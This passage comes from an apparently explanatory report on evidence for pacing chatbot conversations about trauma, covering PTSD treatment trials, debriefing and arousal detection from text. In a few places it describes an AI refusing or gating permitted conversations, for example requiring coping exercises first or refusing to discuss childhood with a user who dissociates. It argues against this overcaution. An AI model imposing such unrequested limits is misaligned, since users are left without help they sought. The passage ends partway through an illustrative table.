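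Dissociation is a more plausible reason to prepare someone. *An examination of the influence of a sequential treatment on the course* (2012) looked again at the women in Cloitre's 2010 trial. Among those who dissociated a lot at the start, skills training followed by memory work reduced dissociation more than the other treatments did. Women who were still highly dissociative at the end of treatment continued to improve afterwards if they had started with skills training, but lost some of their gains if they had started with counselling. Dissociation at the start did not change which treatment worked best for PTSD symptoms. These results have the same weakness as the original trial, since nobody went straight to exposure. In IMPACT, dissociation did not predict who would do badly in any of the treatments.

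*Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* describes a randomised trial of 59 patients with dissociative identity disorder or a similar disorder. All had individual therapy, and one group also attended 20 stabilisation sessions. Dissociative symptoms did not improve in either group. Daily functioning improved somewhat more with the extra sessions, but PTSD symptoms improved only in the group without them. The trial gives reason to doubt this particular stabilisation course, but it didn't test whether such patients can safely start treatment by working on their traumatic memories.

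### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

Van Vliet's team and Oprel's both predicted that preparation would improve results, and neither found that it did. This doesn't prove that the treatments are equally good. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large.

The trials were too small to rule out a small difference between treatment with and without preparation. Oprel and colleagues recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. After one year, each group's average score was uncertain by about six points in either direction, and a patient had to improve by six points to count as having responded to treatment. The EMDR trial produced conflicting results,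 both of which could be due to chance. Patients' own ratings improved by 1.54 standard deviations with EMDR alone and by 0.93 with preparation, but the later analysis found more recoveries with preparation.

Most patients in IMPACT improved without stabilisation, and their gains lasted for a year. For patients like these, some defenders of phases were therefore wrong to say that memory work can't have lasting benefits without stabilisation. It is still uncertain whether preparation makes treatment somewhat better, as Cloitre more modestly claims, or somewhat worse by delaying the part that works.

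New trials may narrow the range. *Does a PHASEd approach enhance outcomes for trauma-focused cognitive therapy*, an ISRCTN registry entry, describes a British trial comparing the same cognitive therapy with and without phases in people with complex PTSD. The trial will also examine whether patients find one version more acceptable, which matters if preparation mainly affects people's willingness to start. Syfrah, a clinical trials website, describes a planned study comparing prolonged exposure with modular therapy, fitted to the individual patient, in 228 adults with complex PTSD. Modular therapy is closer to the approach Karatzias and Cloitre now recommend than a fixed course of STAIR is.

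### The people in the trials, and the therapists

The patients in these trials were often very unwell. In IMPACT, 57% were currently depressed, 60% had a personality disorder, and 43% had been severely suicidal in the previous month. The evidence that exposure works therefore includes people with serious problems.

But Oprel and colleagues excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past three months, or who had a specific plan and had begun to prepare. They also excluded people with a recent severe addiction or self-injury that had put them in hospital. The EMDR trial excluded people in immediate danger of suicide. Syfrah lists acute suicidality, dissociative identity disorder and a major current life crisis among the exclusions in the Norwegian trial. Everyone in IMPACT had also agreed to a treatment that would include exposure, so the results don't cover people who dreaded it too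 much to enrol.

Serious incidents were rare. In IMPACT, two patients receiving weekly exposure were hospitalized, one after a suicide attempt and the other because of increased suicidal thoughts. One patient in the skills group was also hospitalized after a suicide attempt. Oprel's team considered these incidents related to the study. They are too few to show that any one treatment was safer, but they show why it mattered that someone was monitoring the patients.

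The therapists in IMPACT averaged ten years' experience in mental health services. They had to pass an exam with practice patients and attended group supervision every week. The 27 therapists in Van Vliet's study already had advanced training in EMDR. A chatbot works without that supervision, so the safety record of these treatments doesn't apply to it.

### Phases are not pacing

None of these trials varied how deep a therapist went from one minute to the next, but the therapists had ways to adjust to the patient. In IMPACT, therapist and patient first ranked the traumatic experiences together. Van Vliet's therapists taught no relaxation before EMDR, but they addressed patients' worst fears about treatment, such as losing control or being overwhelmed by memories. When a patient got stuck on a memory, the therapist intervened to help the patient continue.

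The patients who did well without a preparatory phase therefore had some help getting ready, and their therapists may have done a good deal of titration, adjusting the memory work to the patient's arousal. To test whether titration matters, researchers would need to give two groups the same memory work and have therapists titrate it in only one of them.

The trials are evidence against requiring the man on the step to complete a course of coping exercises before a model will talk with him about that evening. They do not show what the model should do if he begins to panic ten minutes into the story, and none of them tested a one-off conversation.

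## Does arousal during a session change what depth does?

Pacing is based on the assumption that the same question or interpretation can help a person when they are calm and harm them when they are overwhelmed. To test this, researchers would have to measure someone's arousal during a conversation and then randomly choose whether the next reply goes deeper, but the trials of preparation did neither.

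A simple equation makes the claim more exact:

benefit of going deeper = b + d × arousal

Arousal runs from 0 (calm) to 1 (overwhelmed), b is the benefit to a calm person, and d is how much that benefit changes as arousal rises. A negative d is necessary to justify pacing, but not sufficient. Suppose a question about a painful memory relieves a calm person by 4 points on some scale, and d is −3 (both numbers are invented). An overwhelmed person would still gain 1 point, so the helper should ask the question. The question would harm them only if d were below −4. The equation leaves out numbness, which would need a curve that falls at both ends.

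No study on this subject estimates d directly. Some researchers varied depth without measuring arousal during the session, and others measured arousal but let the therapist decide the depth.

### Emotional debriefing after a recent trauma

The best experimental evidence for pacing comes from debriefing, a single conversation about a recent trauma that aims to prevent PTSD. *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002) described it as standard clinical practice despite conflicting findings. A Cochrane review, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, found no evidence that it works. In one trial, people who had been debriefed had about 2.5 times the odds of having PTSD a year later. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

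That result shows that a well-meant conversation about trauma can do harm, but not whether emotional depth is the reason. Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tried to find out by separating the emotional and educational parts of the usual session. They randomly assigned 236 adults in Amsterdam, about two weeks after an assault or accident, to one of three groups. In emotional debriefing, people described the facts and their first thoughts, then reconstructed the event and their feelings in detail. Educational debriefing also covered facts and thoughts, followed by stress symptoms and ways of coping. The third group had no debriefing. Each session lasted up to an hour.

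Interviewers who did not know which group a person was in scored PTSD symptoms from 0 to 68.

| Average PTSD score | Emotional debriefing | Educational debriefing | No debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 19.9 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| After 2 weeks | 18.1 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| After 6 weeks | 14.4 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| After 6 months | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The groups did not differ significantly overall. But 59 people had started with at least two of the five hyperarousal symptoms of PTSD, which include poor sleep and being easily startled. Among them, those who had emotional debriefing had significantly more PTSD symptoms at six weeks than those who had no debriefing (*P* = 0.005 for the interaction). Early flashbacks or avoidance did not change the effect of debriefing in this way. Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that expressing strong feelings raised arousal so much in people who were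 already aroused that they could not store the memory properly, and may also have weakened their sense of control.

This is the pattern pacing predicts, but the evidence for it is thin. The 59 people were spread over three groups, with about 20 in each, and this was one positive result among several subgroup comparisons. The difference was also between emotional debriefing and no debriefing. Hyperaroused people who had emotional debriefing did not do significantly worse than those who had educational debriefing, so the trial can't show that emotional depth caused the harm. It also measured symptoms people had before the session, and someone who has slept badly for two weeks can still talk calmly during it.

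The harm had also faded by six months, though in other trials it lasted longer. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* reports on a randomised trial of 106 people admitted to hospital after a road accident. Those assigned to debriefing mostly had it within 24 to 48 hours. After four months, it had not helped them and may have set them back. According to Sijbrandij and colleagues, the adverse effects were more pronounced after three years. Sijbrandij's team wonders whether the four assessment interviews in its own trial helped everyone recover.

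Debriefing is a poor guide to the case of the man on the step, because he is remembering something from decades ago. It is a better guide for someone who writes to a chatbot a few days after a car crash, jumpy and unable to sleep. The trial gives the model some reason not to press that person for every feeling, but no reason to stop them from telling the story, since the educational group also told theirs.

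### Distraction when emotion is strong

Laboratory experiments come closer to testing the effect of arousal in the moment. Gal Sheppes, James Gross and colleagues exposed people to unpleasant pictures or the threat of electric shocks, then let them choose between distraction (thinking of something else) and reappraisal (thinking about the situation in a way that changed its meaning). People tended to choose reappraisal when the emotion was mild and distraction when it was intense. Because the researchers controlled the intensity, they could conclude that it caused the change in choice.

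Their explanation is that distraction blocks emotional information before it grows stronger, while reappraisal requires a person to attend to it. *Emotional extremes inhibit emotional clarity*, a dissertation, adds another possible mechanism. People must interpret and label their arousal to have a distinct emotion such as shame or grief, and the dissertation presents evidence that arousal itself disrupts this process. If so, the most upset people may find it hardest to answer "What are you feeling?"

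These experiments varied arousal but measured which strategy people preferred, which may not be the one that helps them. A man who turns on the television every time a memory comes back would also choose distraction. Distraction may be enough for a picture that is gone in seconds, but his memory will return. The participants also had to reappraise alone, whereas a helper can do part of that work by suggesting a new meaning.

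The results support offering to drop a subject when the user's emotions are intense. They support letting the user decide at least as much as inferring the user's state, because participants adjusted to intensity on their own.

### A middling amount of strong emotion

Therapists who work with emotion often assume that some arousal is necessary. If too much prevents thought and too little leaves the problem unaddressed, moderate arousal should work best.

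Carryer and Greenberg (2010), in *Optimal levels of emotional arousal in experiential therapy of depression*, found that pattern in 38 people. Experiential therapy encourages clients to feel and express emotion in the session. The researchers rated how strongly each client expressed emotion in the client's three most highly aroused sessions. Clients improved most when the frequency of highly aroused expression was about 25%, and less the further it was from that figure in either direction. This pattern and the quality of the client-therapist relationship together accounted for 30% of the differences in how much depression improved.

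Nobody varied arousal or depth in this study, so recovery may have led to the pattern, since clients who are already recovering may find it easier to cry for a while and then think about why. With 38 people, the peak of the curve could easily lie some distance from 25%. The 25% figure also describes each client's most emotional sessions, not typical ones, and these clients had depression rather than PTSD.

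Even taken at face value, the result doesn't support keeping people calm, because the clients who did best were highly aroused for much of the time in those sessions. According to *How does client expressed emotional arousal relate to outcome in experiential therapy* (2017), the theory behind such findings is that arousal matters because it makes further emotional processing easier. A measure of arousal would give the same score to a client who cries and realises that she is angry with her mother and to one who cries just as hard but repeats the same sentence.

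Rising arousal may even be a sign that something useful is about to happen. In *Strike while the iron is hot*, Nardone, Pascual-Leone and Kramer (2022) observed 39 self-critical students in a two-chair exercise, where a person speaks in turn as the critic and as the one being criticised. The students' arousal tended to increase before they put their unmet needs into words. Suppose the man's messages become more agitated just before he would have written, "I wanted him to come and get me." A model that responded with a breathing exercise would interrupt him at the wrong moment. The study was observational and the students were not trauma patients, but the findings are a reason not to treat every rise in arousal as a danger.

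### Trials of Somatic Experiencing

Somatic Experiencing should be a good test of titration, since the therapist deliberately moves the client between activation and calm. Brom, Stokar and colleagues (2017) ran what they describe as the first randomised trial, reported in *Somatic Experiencing for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The 33 people with PTSD who received 15 weekly sessions improved significantly more than the 30 on a waiting list.

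A waiting list is a weak comparison for this purpose. People in treatment also had a therapist's attention for 15 weeks, an explanation of their symptoms, and practice in noticing their bodies. Therapists and clients have also credited touch, which a chatbot can't offer. Any of these could explain the improvement.

Andersen, Lahav and colleagues (2017) noted in *A randomized controlled trial of brief Somatic Experiencing* that clinicians used the method widely but that it still needed a trial against an active treatment. A larger trial, *Somatic Experiencing® for patients with low back pain* (Andersen, Ellegaard and colleagues, 2020), compared physiotherapy alone with physiotherapy plus up to 12 sessions of Somatic Experiencing in 114 patients with low back pain and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The extra sessions made no significant difference to any outcome at any point. Both groups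 became much less disabled by their pain, and their post-traumatic symptoms fell slightly.

The result is disappointing for the therapy but not decisive for titration, because the study mainly aimed to reduce disability from back pain and patients did not need to have full PTSD to take part. *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of a group-adapted Somatic Experiencing®* (Ayudia, Purba and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test a group version with Indonesian women who have survived sexual assault.

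A comparison with prolonged exposure would be more informative, because exposure therapists ask patients to stay with the memory for much longer. *Veterans' experiences of somatic experiencing and prolonged exposure therapies* draws on a randomised trial of these two treatments, but it reports interviews with 30 participants about what therapy was like, not how far their symptoms fell. Even if one therapy clearly reduced symptoms more, titration might not be the reason, because the two differ in many other ways.

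### Getting worse for a while

Patients who become more distressed after starting exposure therapy don't seem to end up much worse off, as they would if high arousal made memory work harmful. In a 2002 study of women with chronic PTSD after an assault, Edna Foa and colleagues found that only a minority had a reliable increase in symptoms once they began recounting the memory. Those women benefited from treatment about as much as the others and were no more likely to drop out. Later studies have also found that temporary worsening is at best weakly related to the final result.

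Concentrating distress into a shorter period doesn't seem to make treatment less effective either. *Massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in military personnel* randomly assigned 138 Australian service members and veterans to exposure sessions held either close together or at the usual intervals. The closely spaced sessions were no less effective after 12 months.

This is good evidence against stopping because someone feels worse this week, but weaker evidence against stopping because someone is panicking now, since Foa's team measured symptoms between sessions. The women who got worse also had a therapist who knew and could respond. A chatbot user who gives up after a bad night would have had the distress without the later benefit.

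#### Dissociation

Numbness is a harder problem for exposure because a patient who has gone blank is not in contact with the memory. Even so, a meta-analysis of psychotherapy trials for PTSD by Hoeboer and colleagues found that people who dissociated more before treatment improved about as much as people who dissociated less. This does not support the common worry, described in *Choosing the right track* (Hoeboer, 2022), that people with PTSD from childhood abuse may gain less from treatment because they are prone to dissociate.

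The meta-analysis is a strong argument against excluding people from trauma-focused treatment because they dissociate. But it measured how much patients tended to dissociate before treatment, not whether they dissociated while the therapist asked about the trauma. A patient who loses track of time at home every week may remain present in the session, or may drift off and come back when the therapist tells them to open their eyes. Hoeboer also notes that trials often exclude people for dissociation or suicidal thoughts, so the most severe cases are probably missing from the evidence.

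"I've dissociated since I was a child" is therefore a poor reason for a chatbot to refuse a conversation about childhood. But a user who writes "I can't feel my hands and the room looks fake" is describing their current state, and the meta-analysis is not evidence that continuing is safe then.

### What interpretation does

Debriefing and exposure mostly bring people into contact with a memory. Researchers have separately studied the effects of interpretation, the deepest level on the depth scale. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 samples with 1,011 patients. For effects within the session, it counts ten favourable results, six neutral and four unfavourable. None of the six studies behind that count tested whether the patient's arousal, or anything else about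 the patient, changed the effect.

Some of the individual findings still matter for pacing. In a study of 20 people with severe grief, patients tended to disclose more emotion and report fewer bare facts after therapists commented on how they defended themselves against feelings. Interpretation can therefore change arousal, so it is hard to tell from recordings which one affected the other. In another study, which covered the first three sessions of 24 patients, interpretations were associated with signs of strain between patient and therapist. The interpretations may have come too early, or therapists may interpret more when a session is already going badly.

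The accuracy of an interpretation seems to matter as well. Researchers studied three patients closely and found that more accurate interpretations tended to be followed by greater emotional involvement. The correlation was 0.54 for the patient who did best in therapy and 0.25 for the one who did worst. A model given only five sentences about a man's father is unlikely to interpret them accurately except by luck.

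The AI may not need to interpret at all. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues describe a small study of three therapies that compared interpretations with open questions inviting the patient to look for a meaning. Both led to similar insight. Patient and therapist worked together slightly better with the questions, though this could be chance. Asking the man "What do you make of it, that this evening is the one that comes back?" leaves the explanation to him, since he was there.

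#### Høglend's randomised trial

Most of these studies only correlated what therapists did with how patients responded. In *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, Høglend and colleagues (2006) instead randomly assigned 100 patients with depression, anxiety or personality problems to a year of weekly therapy with or without transference interpretations, which are comments on how the patient relates to the therapist. The 52 patients assigned to receive these interpretations had one to three per session, and the other 48 had none.

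The comparison group still received interpretations. For example, a patient might have had a headache since a colleague stopped doing her share of the work. In both groups, the therapist might link the headache to unspoken resentment of the colleague. Only in the transference group would the therapist wonder whether the patient also felt that the therapist wasn't doing enough. The trial varied what the interpretations were about more than how deep they went.

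On average, patients did equally well with and without transference interpretations. Høglend and colleagues had predicted that any advantage would go to patients with a history of mature, stable relationships, since clinicians generally thought that only they could tolerate such comments. Instead, among the 44 patients with poorer relationships, those who had the interpretations ended 0.54 standard deviations higher on clinicians' ratings of how well they functioned (*P* = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.10 chosen for these analyses). Among the 55 with better relationships, those who had them did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

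The benefit is uncertain. It appeared in clinicians' ratings but not in patients' own reports of their relationship problems. Three years after treatment, it had shrunk to 0.37 standard deviations and was no longer significant on its own. Not everyone with poor relationships benefited, either. *Recovery and Nonrecovery After Psychotherapy With Transference Interpretation* (2018) describes two women from the trial who had similar histories and both received these interpretations, but only one recovered.

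#### Piper's contrary results

Earlier research had linked more frequent transference interpretation to worse results. Høglend's 2014 review, *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy*, lists eight studies that found this association. The best known is William Piper's 1991 study of 64 patients in 20-session therapy, for which the review gives a correlation of −0.58.

The contradiction with the trial is smaller than it looks. In a review, Høglend points out that therapists make more transference interpretations when patients are difficult and sessions are hostile, so a bad session may cause the interpretations instead of the reverse. The number of interpretations also differed between studies. In an earlier experiment with 43 patients, Høglend found better results with about one per session than with about six. In Piper's study, the link depended on the quality of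 the patient's relationships. *Understanding the Relationship between Transference Interpretation and Outcome* (Piper, 1993) also treats the patient's characteristics and the working relationship as part of the explanation.

Zilcha-Mano and colleagues cite conflicting findings on who benefits most from interpretation. Patients with more relationship problems gained most in some studies, while those with fewer gained most in others.

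Neither Høglend's trial nor Piper's study shows whether an upset patient should hear an interpretation, because quality of relationships is a lifelong pattern that doesn't change within an hour. Høglend's trial is still a reason to be careful about trusting clinical intuition. Experienced therapists had a plausible theory about who was too fragile for a certain kind of depth, but when Høglend's team tested it, those patients seemed to gain the most. A developer's untested idea of who is too upset for a hard question could be wrong in the same way.

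### Using an optimum as a rule

People may do their best emotional work at some middle level of arousal, but nobody has established where that level is. Carryer and Greenberg's 25% figure comes from one small sample. Sijbrandij and colleagues based the debriefing trial's cut-off of two hyperarousal symptoms on the diagnostic criteria for PTSD, not on evidence of where harm begins. A developer can't use either number to decide whether a chatbot should stop asking questions when a fear score reaches 0.6 or 0.8.

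The 25% figure would also be awkward to program, because it is a frequency, not a ceiling. If a user is highly aroused in five of 20 messages, the conversation matches the supposedly ideal 25%. A model that steadied the user after each of those five messages would be intervening in a conversation that was going well. A model that tracked the percentage instead would have trouble at the start with anyone whose first message was frantic, because that user would be at 100%.

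Ordinary titration is easier to defend as a rule because the helper responds to what the person does with the emotion and doesn't need to know an ideal level of arousal. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues likewise advise therapists to explore how a patient reacts to an interpretation, which may lead to more openness or to strain between them. If the man is upset but adds a detail, corrects the model or makes a connection, the model can go on. It has reason to ease off if he repeats himself, loses track of the conversation or agrees with everything. The model would have to judge his replies correctly, and no trial has tested whether people do better when a helper works this way.

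Chatbots could make that trial easier to run. At several points in a conversation, researchers could ask users who have given informed consent how upset they are, then randomly assign the chatbot to respond with a deeper question, an interpretation or a steadying reply. Asking again a few minutes later and the next day would give a first estimate of d.

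## How well can text reveal a user's arousal?

To match its replies to a user's state, a model has to estimate that state from what the user types. Current models estimate valence fairly well but arousal poorly, and pacing depends mainly on arousal.

### From words to a number

The simplest method uses a lexicon, a list of words that people have rated for valence and arousal, and averages the ratings of the words in a message. This takes little computation but is crude, because the word "calm" lowers the arousal score even in "I'm not calm at all." Researchers can instead train a small language model on messages whose writers have rated their own feelings, so that it learns which phrasing goes with which score.

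A developer can also ask a large language model to rate a user's arousal. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, compared having models give scores directly with having them choose a phrase, such as "somewhat jittery", that a fixed table converted into scores. The phrases worked at least as well. When asked for numbers, the models tended to pick scores that were too strong, so the researchers told them to choose the weakest score the text would support.

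Arousal also seems harder to find inside the models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) looked in two open-weight models for patterns of internal activity that track valence and arousal. The best correlations with valence were 0.83 and 0.76. For arousal, they were at most 0.21 with one set of test stories and at least 0.43 with another, which may have contained more arousal-related wording.

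Ordinary messages often have little such wording. The man on the step writes that he can't sleep because he keeps thinking about that evening. The feeling is clearly unpleasant, but he might type the same sentence lying in bed, heavy and sad, or walking around the kitchen with his heart pounding.

### Why the user's own rating is the better test

Researchers often test emotion detectors against labels from outside raters, who read a message and judge what its writer felt. A detector can match those labels and still be wrong about the writer.

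For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then gave the posts to other people and five language models to label. They scored how well these labels matched the writers' own using F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and has a perfect score of 1. Raters of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, other raters 0.28 and the models 0.40. The models also tended to agree with one another more than the human raters did, so a developer who checked one model against another could overestimate their accuracy. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study covered kinds of emotion, not arousal.

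Newer models still have trouble predicting how people label their own emotions. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with chatbots and tagged their own emotions from a list of 20 words. Eleven models then tried to predict the tags. Ten, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had F1 scores between 0.133 and 0.141. With partial credit for emotions of similar valence and arousal, the best model reached 0.278. The task was hard partly because the words overlap and people could tag as many or as few turns as they liked. But the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as the flagship models, which suggests that the text may not contain the missing information.

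Users' ratings of their own arousal are imperfect too. One user's 6 out of 9 may be another's 8, and some people notice their feelings more readily than others. Someone who has gone numb might honestly report feeling calm. Self-report is therefore a good test of whether a model can recognise agitation, but a weaker one for shutdown.

### The PAIR study

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test for pacing. It studies a companion app, also called PAIR, that estimates the user's emotional state, chooses a way to help and holds a short conversation. The researchers recruited 24 American adults who were not in psychological or psychiatric treatment, and 19 of them, aged 18 to 33, completed the 14-day study. Participants used the app in the morning, in the evening, and whenever something happened that they wanted to talk about. This produced 1,093 sessions, most under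 three minutes long.

In each session, the participant described an event and rated their valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt) on scales from 1 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the description, and the participant couldn't see its estimates. After a conversation of about ten turns, the participant rated themselves again and the model made new estimates from the transcript.

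The model had more information than a general chatbot would have about a stranger. It received a summary of an interview about the participant's life, an earlier event with the participant's own ratings, and up to 150 words of notes on previous sessions, including its past errors. Its instructions had it assess what the event meant to the person, what they had wanted or expected, and how well they could cope.

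| | Correlation before the conversation | Average error before | Correlation after | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.68 | 1.20 points | 0.61 | 1.12 points |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.30 points | 0.50 | 1.19 points |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.65 points | 0.18 | 1.96 points |

Based on squared correlations, the model's first estimates accounted for about 46% of the variation in valence but only about 6% in arousal. A lexicon did far worse, accounting for about 10% of the variation in valence (a correlation of 0.32) and almost none in arousal (0.02).

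A pacing system might not need a precise score if it could tell high arousal from low. When Quan and colleagues divided the scale into 1–5 and 6–9, the model put 62.0% of sessions on the correct side, but chance alone would have given 55.1%. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the model achieved:

kappa = (0.620 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.15

Moving the cutoff for high arousal helped little. The best cutoff gave a kappa of 0.20, and counting only ratings of 8 and 9 as high lowered it to 0.04. Kappa may have fallen partly because such ratings are rare, and some of the sessions that received them were probably happy ones. Even so, a system meant to catch overwhelmed users would need to do well at that end of the scale.

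#### Mistaking a conversation for a calming one

The model's arousal estimates were on average 0.13 points too low before the conversation and 1.1 points too low after it. Participants' own arousal ratings rose by 0.33 over the session, so the model's estimates must have fallen by about 0.63. On average, the model estimated that people had calmed down when they had become slightly more activated.

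The model may have treated supportive talk as calming, although it was instructed not to presume improvement. This error would be especially problematic for titration, because a model could try to steady a frightened user, wrongly infer that it had succeeded, and return to the painful memory too soon.

Eight of the 19 participants described times when the app recognised the general feeling but misjudged its strength. One said it took her emotions as "way too extreme", and another explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Some changed how they wrote as a result. One softened her wording to avoid exaggerated replies, while another began stating how strongly she felt. A detector can thus change the text it analyses, and the softened messages could hide real distress later.

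User satisfaction would not have revealed these errors. Participants rated how well the app understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average, and these ratings had almost no relation to the accuracy of its estimates. They felt understood when the app asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. So a model can make someone feel understood without accurately estimating their arousal. This is encouraging for support in general, but it doesn't help a system that uses the estimate to decide when to go deeper.

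#### Did people feel better?

On average, valence rose by 0.53 points and dominance by 0.47. The changes depended on how people felt at the start.

| State before the conversation | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | +1.88 | −0.55 |
| Dejected | +1.21 | +0.78 |
| Excited | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Calm | +0.30 | +0.91 |

Anxious people became calmer and dejected people became more active, which looks like the effect pacing is supposed to have. But the study had no control group, and people who start a session feeling unusually bad tend to feel better soon anyway. Describing the event may also have helped by itself. One participant said writing a problem down made it feel smaller. A comparison with people who only kept a diary would show how much the conversation added.

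The app chose among four strategies: changing the situation, shifting attention, thinking about the event differently, and acting on the reaction, for example by breathing slowly. Average gains in valence ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 points, with no detectable difference between strategies (*p* = 0.90). The choice of strategy may matter little, or each strategy may have suited the people who received it, since the app chose strategies to fit its estimate of the user's state. Randomly assigning strategies would distinguish these explanations, but 19 people would be too few to detect a small difference.

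Being misread was associated with feeling worse. Twelve participants corrected the app in some sessions but not in others. Their valence fell by about 0.27 points in the sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 in the others. The mistakes may have upset people, or people who were feeling worse may have been more likely to correct the app.

A second paper from Quan's team, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), reports the same arousal correlation as the first and a valence correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.68. Both papers describe the same 1,093 sessions from the same deployment, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

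### A larger test: SemEval-2026 Task 2

SemEval runs competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language data. Task 2 in 2026 used texts that American service workers wrote over several years in answer to the question "How are you feeling?", either as short essays or as lists of feeling words. The workers rated their own valence and arousal, with only three levels for arousal. The test set had 1,737 texts from 91 people.

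Hryhoryeva and colleagues had the best arousal result of 25 teams, a correlation of 0.55. Their system gave GPT-5 example texts with the writers' own ratings. For people who also appeared in the training data, the examples were their own texts, and much of the system's success on arousal came from those people. This suggests that a chatbot could improve by learning how a particular user's words relate to their feelings, but it would first have to collect that user's ratings.

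The finding may not generalize. *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting* (Noor, Latif and colleagues, 2026) used the same data, and its main text model had a higher arousal correlation for new users (0.54) than for familiar ones (0.37).

The 0.55 is also hard to compare with PAIR's 0.24. People asked how they feel often say so, whereas PAIR's participants described events. The competition's score also combines the ability to tell usually agitated people from usually calm ones with the ability to track changes in one person's arousal, which is what pacing needs.

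The combined score can be misleading. Noor and colleagues tested a simple rule that ignored the text and predicted that a person's arousal would equal the average of their last three ratings. It scored 0.46, slightly more than the main text model's 0.45. But its correlation with changes within the same person was −0.08, so the rule identified people who tended to be agitated without predicting when they would be. The text model's correlation with those changes was 0.43, which is better than PAIR's result but explains only about 18% of the variation.

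Knowing a user's usual arousal level wouldn't be enough to estimate their current level, because about 84% of the variation in arousal in the training data was within the same person over time. Errors were also largest when arousal was high, averaging 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.29 for moderate arousal. High ratings were rare, and the model's estimates were too close to the middle. A pacing system with this bias would tend to underestimate arousal in the users it most needed to notice.

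#### Forecasting the next change

Knowing where a user's arousal is heading would also be useful. In another part of the competition, systems had to predict how much a person's rating would change by their next entry. For arousal, predictions based only on previous ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual changes. Adding the text in a simple model reduced this to 0.41, and Hryhoryeva's winning system reached 0.68 without using text.

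These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because someone already at the top of the scale can only stay there or come down. If successive ratings were completely unrelated, the previous rating would still correlate with the change at a magnitude of about 0.71, because high ratings would usually be followed by lower ones. The test had only 46 cases, and entries were typically more than six hours apart, so it offers little guidance on whether the man on the step will be panicking in five minutes.

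### Why shutdown is hard to see

As the Mind Companion example showed, a short, flat message can come from someone who has gone numb, but the sender may also be calm, bored, or typing with one hand.

Even a correct arousal score doesn't separate people who are tired, calm or numb. On the scale used for the SemEval data, "sluggish, tired", "quiet" and "content, calm" all have the lowest arousal and differ only in valence. Valence helps separate tiredness from contentment, but a numb person may feel neither good nor bad and so choose "quiet". AttuneBench's emotion words include "jittery" and "nervous" but no word for numbness, and PAIR's ratings had no question about feeling unreal or far away. A model could do well on all these tests without ever having identified a dissociated user.

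PAIR shows that message length could easily mislead a system that tracks arousal. Participants' messages became 4.3% shorter each day, a drop of more than 40% between the first day and the last, yet they rated the app as more helpful over the same period. Some had learned to be concise, and one kept his openings short because he knew the app would ask for more. Another shared less because she was tired of repetitive advice. A rule that treated shorter messages as a sign of shutdown would have been wrong in the first two cases and would have misclassified irritation as numbness in the third.

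Even a sudden change is ambiguous. If the man writes three long paragraphs about the step and then answers "dunno" to a question about his father's face, the question may have been too much for him, or he may have decided to go to bed.

### Voice, typing rhythm and wearables

A speaker's voice could supply what the words leave out, since pitch, loudness, speed and pauses can all change when someone is agitated. PAIR's participants spoke in 221 of the 1,093 sessions, but the app lost this information by turning their speech into text before estimating their emotions. Quan and colleagues suggest adding tone of voice, but they didn't test whether it would improve the arousal estimates. ER-EDF uses the sound of the voice, but its fixed list could assign the same high arousal to a mildly annoyed speaker and a furious one.

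Typing rhythm would suit written chat better because it needs no microphone. Long pauses, bursts of fast typing and repeated deletions might mean that someone is struggling, or that they have a new phone or have stepped away. An app would need to learn each person's normal rhythm before changes in it meant much, and it would have to record keystrokes, which most people don't expect when they type a message.

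A heart rate watch or a sweat sensor measures bodily activation more directly than text does. Neither can tell fear from excitement or from running upstairs, but text reveals valence fairly well, so the two could complement each other. A racing pulse alongside "yeah, fine" would be a useful warning, particularly if numbness can set in while the body is still highly activated. But the man on the step may not own such a device, or may not want a chatbot to read his pulse. These signals also raise greater privacy concerns than his words alone.

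The easiest way to get another signal is to ask the user. Quan and colleagues propose a brief confirmation step, so the user can correct an interpretation before the app acts on it. PAIR's participants rated themselves twice in every session, so frequent ratings are at least possible. However, these participants were paid, and someone in distress might find the scales annoying.

### What a fairly good detector would get wrong

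Suppose a developer builds a detector that is much better than PAIR's. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 users discussing something painful, 100 are overwhelmed. The detector flags 70% of the users who are overwhelmed (its sensitivity) and does not flag 80% of those who aren't (its specificity).

| | Overwhelmed | Not overwhelmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
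| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

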